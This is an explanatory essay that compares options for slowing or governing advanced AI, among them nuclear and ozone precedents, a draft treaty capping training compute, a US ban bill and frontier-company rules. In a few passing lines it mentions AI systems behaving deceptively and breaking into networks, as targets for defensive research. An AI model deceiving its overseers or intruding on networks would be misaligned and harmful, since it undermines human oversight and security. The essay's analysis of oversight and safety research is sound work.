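Governments have controlled several dangerous technologies without trying to keep poor countries poor. Sometimes they paid poorer countries to cooperate or gave them longer to comply, and in other cases they only refused to lend them money for a particular kind of industry. None of these technologies is much like AI, but people who draft rules for AI borrow heavily from the earlier agreements.

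Five questions help compare these approaches with broad restriction: how much delay or safety each provides, who bears the burden, whether those people consented, whether governments can enforce it, and whether they can reverse it.

### Reactors in return for renouncing the bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty promised them access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses such as electricity. It now has 191 members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of its main models for a treaty on AI.

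In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason. But it has failed in some cases. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Iran stayed in, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few months after India's nuclear tests in 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh published an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid", in which he accused the five recognised nuclear powers of denying everybody else a means of security that they kept for themselves. Those powers had promised to work towards disarmament, but thirty years later they still had thousands of warheads.

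India's experience also shows how losing access to one technology can affect an economy. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and for more than three decades they sold India very little nuclear fuel or equipment. The Indian economy still grew by about 6% a year from the early 1990s until 2008, when the group made an exception for India. But coal can replace nuclear power, and there may be no such substitute for AI if it becomes important to most industries.

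### A fund and ten extra years for the ozone layer

CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got an extra ten years to comply.

That was not enough for China and India, which did not want to pay to replace equipment because of a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both countries soon joined the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The fund has spent more than $4 billion. Seven rich and seven developing countries run it, and if they have to vote, a decision needs a majority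 of each group.

The Montreal Protocol does well on all five questions. It is working, the countries that caused most of the damage paid most of the cost, and every UN member has joined. Members restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries had little reason to stay out. Cheating has been rare enough to correct. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after a crackdown.

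AI is harder to restrict than CFCs for two reasons. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody knows how to build a safe substitute for the most advanced AI. Damage to the ozone layer also builds up gradually, so it mattered little if a small user stopped ten years late. If a single dangerous AI system could kill everybody, a grace period for building one would defeat the purpose of the restriction. The Montreal Protocol's fund and the shared control over it would be much easier to copy.

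### Climate duties and loans for gas

Burning fossil fuels has driven economic growth for two centuries, so climate policy raises the conflict between safety and development more directly. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all should act but rich ones should do more and go first. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country submits a plan but chooses its own target. None of these agreements requires a poor country to grow more slowly.

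The World Bank Group's limits on lending are probably the nearest precedent for curbing development in poor countries to reduce a global risk. In 2017 it announced that it would stop financing oil and gas extraction after 2019. It made an exception for gas projects in the poorest countries if they improved poor people's access to energy and fitted the country's Paris Agreement commitments, according to UA.News' *Bessent urges World Bank to lift oil and gas funding ban*. The aim was to limit oil and gas rather than growth itself.

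Campaigners argue that the limits also protect poor countries. In Scoop's *The World Bank Is Making Bad Economic Decisions*, several groups point out that a gas field operates for decades and could become worthless as the world moves to cleaner energy, leaving the country with the debt. Almost 90% of the Bank's energy finance is loans. Mail & Guardian's *IFC’s new gas projects will destroy Africa* (2026), an opinion article, adds that renewable energy is cheaper, quicker to build and better suited to remote villages, where many of the 600 million Africans without electricity live. It also objects that people living 500 metres from a Senegalese power station may have had no say in its conversion to gas.

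The African Energy Chamber, an industry body, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure of 600 million people. In New Telegraph's *Oil*, its chairman, NJ Ayuk, calls the growing number of Africans without power morally wrong and notes that Africa produces only about 3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. He wants African countries to use gas now and pay for renewables with the revenue. Other critics have called the limits colonial, including the economist Vijaya Ramachandran, who wrote in 2021 that rich countries' climate policies were "colonialism in green" because those countries kept burning gas at home while refusing to finance it in Africa. But Common Dreams' *The World Bank Must Stop Pushing Fossil Gas in Africa* makes almost the same accusation against the gas loans, which it says would tie the continent to a "neocolonial" role supplying fuel to others.

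The critics have the stronger case on power stations. The World Bank and the African Development Bank want to bring electricity to another 300 million Africans. If each of those people used 500 kilowatt-hours a year, all of it from gas, emissions would rise by about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 0.15% of the world total. Restricting the poorest people's electricity would therefore do very little to protect the climate, much as restricting their economies would do very little to delay AI. The case for limits is better when a gas field mainly supplies foreign buyers, because it can produce far more gas than local people would burn.

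The Bank's current policy roughly follows this distinction. In October 2026 its president, Ajay Banga, said that it would keep supporting gas "where appropriate", according to UA.News' *World Bank to support gas projects where appropriate*. The Bank doesn't finance gas exploration, but it finances some transport and use, including a $140 million project to help Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo import gas. It provided less than $1.5 billion a year for fossil fuels between 2023 and 2025, and almost $10 billion for clean energy. But it has loosened other rules. It ended its ban on financing nuclear power in June 2025. In July 2026, under American pressure, it dropped its target of devoting 45% of its lending to projects with climate benefits.

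The Tribune's *US seeks end to World Bank's oil, gas financing restrictions* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, asked the World Bank to go further and formally end the extraction ban. He argued that the Bank couldn't claim to respect borrowers' priorities while rejecting extraction projects without considering their merits. That is a fair point, even though the United States is the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas and has a commercial interest in finding more customers.

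The lending limits are much milder than a broad restriction, because the Bank is only declining to help and a government can still borrow elsewhere, usually on worse terms. They have still provoked accusations of colonialism, and seven years after they took effect, the Bank's largest shareholder is trying to end them. A restriction on whole economies would face stronger objections and have to last several times as long.

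### A treaty to cap AI training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want every country to stop developing more capable general AI until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in late 2024. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owned a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered data centre that inspectors could visit.

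Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered cluster is too slow for a banned run. But like any fixed limit on chips, the cap would weaken as methods improve. Each year, researchers have cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, after four years the same 16 chips could achieve in nine days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips. The drafters dislike restricting research, but think that otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

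Such a treaty could delay AI by years or decades, compared with hours or days from restricting development in poorer countries. The direct costs would fall mainly on AI companies and their investors, though everyone would wait longer for any cures that more capable AI might find. Exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles would reduce that loss.

### Whether rivals would sign

The treaty depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another would probably catch up in a couple of years.

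They think that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. Whether it would depends on what governments fear most. Suppose that a government values winning the race at 50 points, loses 50 points if its rival wins, and has to spend 10 points to compete. If its rival has stopped, and competing carries a 10% risk of extinction, then going ahead alone is worth

0.9 × 50 − 10 − 0.1 × X = 35 − 0.1 × X

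where X is how bad the government considers extinction. Stopping is better if X is more than 350, or seven times as bad as losing the race. Most people would consider extinction far worse than that. But if the rival keeps going and the risk stays at 10%, stopping means a 90% chance of losing the race and no reduction in the danger, so the government does better by competing, however much it fears extinction. In this example, both governments would be willing to stop, but only if each could be sure that the other had stopped.

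The draft relies heavily on inspection. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, though neither the United States nor China would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s by their size and power consumption. Clusters of fewer than 100 H100s would be much harder to find.

Timing is another difficulty. The authors wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially by themselves. They warned that once systems could, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and use is much harder to inspect. AI agents now do part of AI research, so the draft probably already needs such controls.

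### What the draft treaty offers everyone else

Countries with no frontier AI could buy AI chips from other members with little difficulty, rent computing power, and keep using existing AI systems. They would pay nothing towards the treaty's regular budget. This resembles the nuclear bargain but is fairer in one respect, because the training cap would bind the strongest countries from the first day.

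The voting arrangements are much less fair. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, each with a veto, and could amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement. The proposal compares this council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, including many developing countries. An Indian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors in its data centre. The two governments would also have to approve every sale of equipment for making AI chips.

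The cap might also preserve existing inequalities. By mid-2025, developers had used more computing power than the treaty would allow to train each of between 50 and 100 models. Their owners could keep using and selling them, but an Indian company could never train an equivalent. The loss might be modest at first, since people can download many of these models for free. It would be greater for countries that want their own AI industry.

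Countries that refused to join would face something closer to a broad restriction. Members could sell them ordinary advanced chips only with permission. The draft's definition of "advanced" covers chips made with methods from around 2011, including those in most phones and many cars. Members might also impose economic sanctions. If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

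So consent to the treaty would be real but not entirely free. A poor country that refused to join only because it disliked American and Chinese control could lose access to chips for its phone network, even if it had no plans to build dangerous AI.

### An American ban

The United States could also act first. On September 3, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator has written safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

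According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad. Combined with a pause at home, such controls could delay the world's most advanced AI, which existing export controls are not meant to do.

A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this covers systems already on sale. The bill is unlikely to pass soon because Republicans control Congress and President Trump has resisted greater oversight.

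Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest in *Automation and Its Discontents* that AI safety advocates could create the missing support by letting automation destroy jobs quickly, or even encouraging it, and then joining the resulting labour movement in demanding a global ban. They argue that a slow transition would give governments time to placate workers with small concessions.

They admit this is "ethically dubious", but think it better than waiting for a deadly accident, partly because people usually accept job losses from automation for the sake of long-run prosperity. That defence is weak here, since the strategy aims to stop the technology before most of the prosperity arrives. The strategy also has the same moral fault as broad restriction, because it uses people's hardship, including that of call-centre workers in poorer countries, to delay AI. And if unions found out that their new allies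 had encouraged the layoffs, they would probably end the alliance.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a much less demanding agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public.

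The proposal sets no limit on computing power and places no obligations on countries without frontier AI. Several developing countries, including India, Indonesia, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, have their own seats in the G20, as does the African Union. Of these countries, only India is poorer by the World Bank's classification, and it may well be sympathetic to the proposal. Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a similar compact in 2025, with human oversight and safety built into AI systems. But he also wanted technology to be open-source instead of exclusive, which would be hard to combine with a strict treaty because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

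American participation in the compact is doubtful. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's proposal with a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, the compact would not cover most of the companies it is meant to influence. Even if the country joined, the principles might be too vague to delay anything, though prompt reporting of incidents could help governments decide when stricter measures are needed.

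### Rules for the companies at the frontier

A government doesn't need a treaty to regulate companies on its own territory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The American federal government has relied on persuasion, and in June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with officials before release.

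Some people in the industry want more than this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and independent audits, and include ways to manage the pace of frontier AI development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company that fears being overtaken may support such a law because it would bind its competitors too.

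Such rules do well on most of the five questions. They put the cost on the businesses that create the danger and would hardly affect others, such as a garment worker in Dhaka. Inspectors have only a few companies to visit, and a legislature can repeal a bad rule.

Rules on releasing AI models may not slow development very much. If a government requires three months of testing before release, the company can still use the new model internally during that time to help build the next one. Rules meant to slow development would have to cover training and internal use. Companies might also move abroad, although finished data centres are hard to relocate.

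The tests are another weakness. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, but can't certify that the system is safe if nobody knows how to test for safety.

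### Speeding up protection

Differential technological development would address that problem directly, by funding safety research and defences so that they arrive before the dangers. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace. The 2015 GiveWell post gives the example of a world that develops advanced AI in 2050 and, in 2060, the ability to build things atom by atom, which could also be dangerous. Speeding up AI would not reduce the second danger, because AI would come first anyway. Moving a defence from 2065 to 2055 could make a great difference, because it would then arrive before the danger.

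For AI, useful defences include methods for detecting deceptive behaviour, automatic repair of software flaws and early warning of new diseases. Spending on them could grow a lot. The American government's AI testing institute receives about $10 million a year, and its British counterpart gets about eight times as much. The world spends $10 million on data centres roughly every five minutes. Poorer countries would benefit too, since a hospital in Nairobi can install the same software repair as one in New York.

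Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them, as with certain biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, AI systems might learn to break into computer networks before anyone has used AI to repair all those networks. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would enable at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against.

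Safety research can also make AI more useful and so attract more investment. Sterri and Skjelbred mention a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which began partly as safety work and helped make chatbots a commercial success. They also discuss Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument that preventing small accidents could remove the warnings that might persuade the public to support a ban.

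That last argument seems a weak guide to action, because the accidents would harm people and might not persuade anyone. The point about commercial success is a better reason for care. Funders can favor work that helps outsiders check AI systems or defend against them over work that mainly makes the systems more profitable. Nobody knows how much safety a given amount of money would buy, but this approach needs no agreement between rivals and doesn't make any country poorer.

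### Less growth in rich countries

A small group of economists and environmental researchers agree that growth makes AI more dangerous but would begin with rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy nations. Supporters of post-growth think extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, while economic activity continues to use up energy and materials.

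O'Neill and colleagues argue that competition for profit rewards speed over safety, and that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth might pursue growth in ways that harm humanity. They propose limits on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets", taxes on environmental damage and not-for-profit ownership of the leading AI laboratories. They also favour AI that people use as a tool over agents that make decisions for them, and want AI to be governed as a shared global resource.

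This approach is almost the reverse, in fairness terms, of a broad restriction on poorer countries, because the burden would fall on the societies that build frontier AI. Their citizens could vote on it and have more income to spare. The paper also criticises the present arrangement, in which workers in the Global South do much of the insecure data work and a few companies in the North keep most of the value.

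The connection between growth and dangerous AI is less convincing. Companies don't train their systems to maximise GDP, and a government-owned laboratory racing a foreign rival might take just as many risks. Slower growth would also be an indirect way to gain time. If rich economies stopped growing for five years instead of growing by 2% a year, they would end up about 9% smaller than otherwise. Even if the world's AI computing power shrank by the same proportion, this would delay AI by only about 40 days at recent rates of growth in computing. Poorer countries would lose export sales and money sent home by relatives working abroad. The compute budgets could slow AI much more with little of this harm, and people can support them without accepting the rest of post-growth economics.

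### How the options compare

The estimates in this table assume that advanced AI is only a few years away.

| Option | Delay or safety gained | Who bears most of the cost | Consent | Enforcement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad restriction on poorer countries | Hours or days | People in those countries | None | Needs many governments for decades | Can't restore lives or schooling |
| Treaty capping training | Years or decades if it holds | AI companies, and people waiting for better AI | Governments join, but two decide | Feasible for large clusters, hard for research | Needs American and Chinese agreement |
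| American ban alone | About six months | American AI companies | American voters | Strong at home, weak abroad | Congress can repeal it |
| Manchester Compact | Little delay, better information | AI companies | G20 governments | Undecided | Easy |
| Rules for frontier companies | Perhaps months, if they cover internal use | The companies | National legislatures | Few companies to inspect | Easy |
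| Faster work on protection | No delay, unknown gain in safety | Taxpayers and donors | Mostly voluntary | Little to enforce | Funding can stop at any time |
| No growth in rich countries for five years | About 40 days | People in rich countries and their trading partners | Voters in rich countries | Difficult to sustain | Lost income is hard to recover |

The options that could gain the most time also need the most international cooperation. A government that can't get a treaty can still regulate its own companies and fund safety research, and doing both would make compliance with a later treaty easier to verify. Governments have never tried to halt a technology that was advancing as quickly as AI and earning as much money, so any estimate of how much time a treaty would gain is partly guesswork.

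### Better terms for countries without frontier AI

A treaty could borrow more from the ozone agreement than the present draft does. Poorer countries could hold half the seats on a body that decides on access, exemptions and spending, while the United States and China kept control of sensitive inspections. Members could guarantee supervised computing power to hospitals, universities and small companies. If AI companies paid 1% of the roughly $1 trillion the world spends on data centres each year into a similar fund, it would have about $10 billion a year, more than twice what the ozone fund has spent in over three decades.

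The treaty could also exempt ordinary chips from its penalties. A country that refused to sign would lose access to large AI clusters but could still buy chips for phones, cars and irrigation pumps. This would weaken the pressure to join, but only slightly for a country that wanted the clusters.

The draft treaty has no end date, so poorer countries could reasonably worry that a temporary measure would become a permanent privilege for the United States and China. If the treaty instead lasted ten years and could be renewed only with the support of countries outside the council, the two governments would have to justify each extension. However, a government that intended to race ahead could spend the last few years preparing for the treaty to expire.
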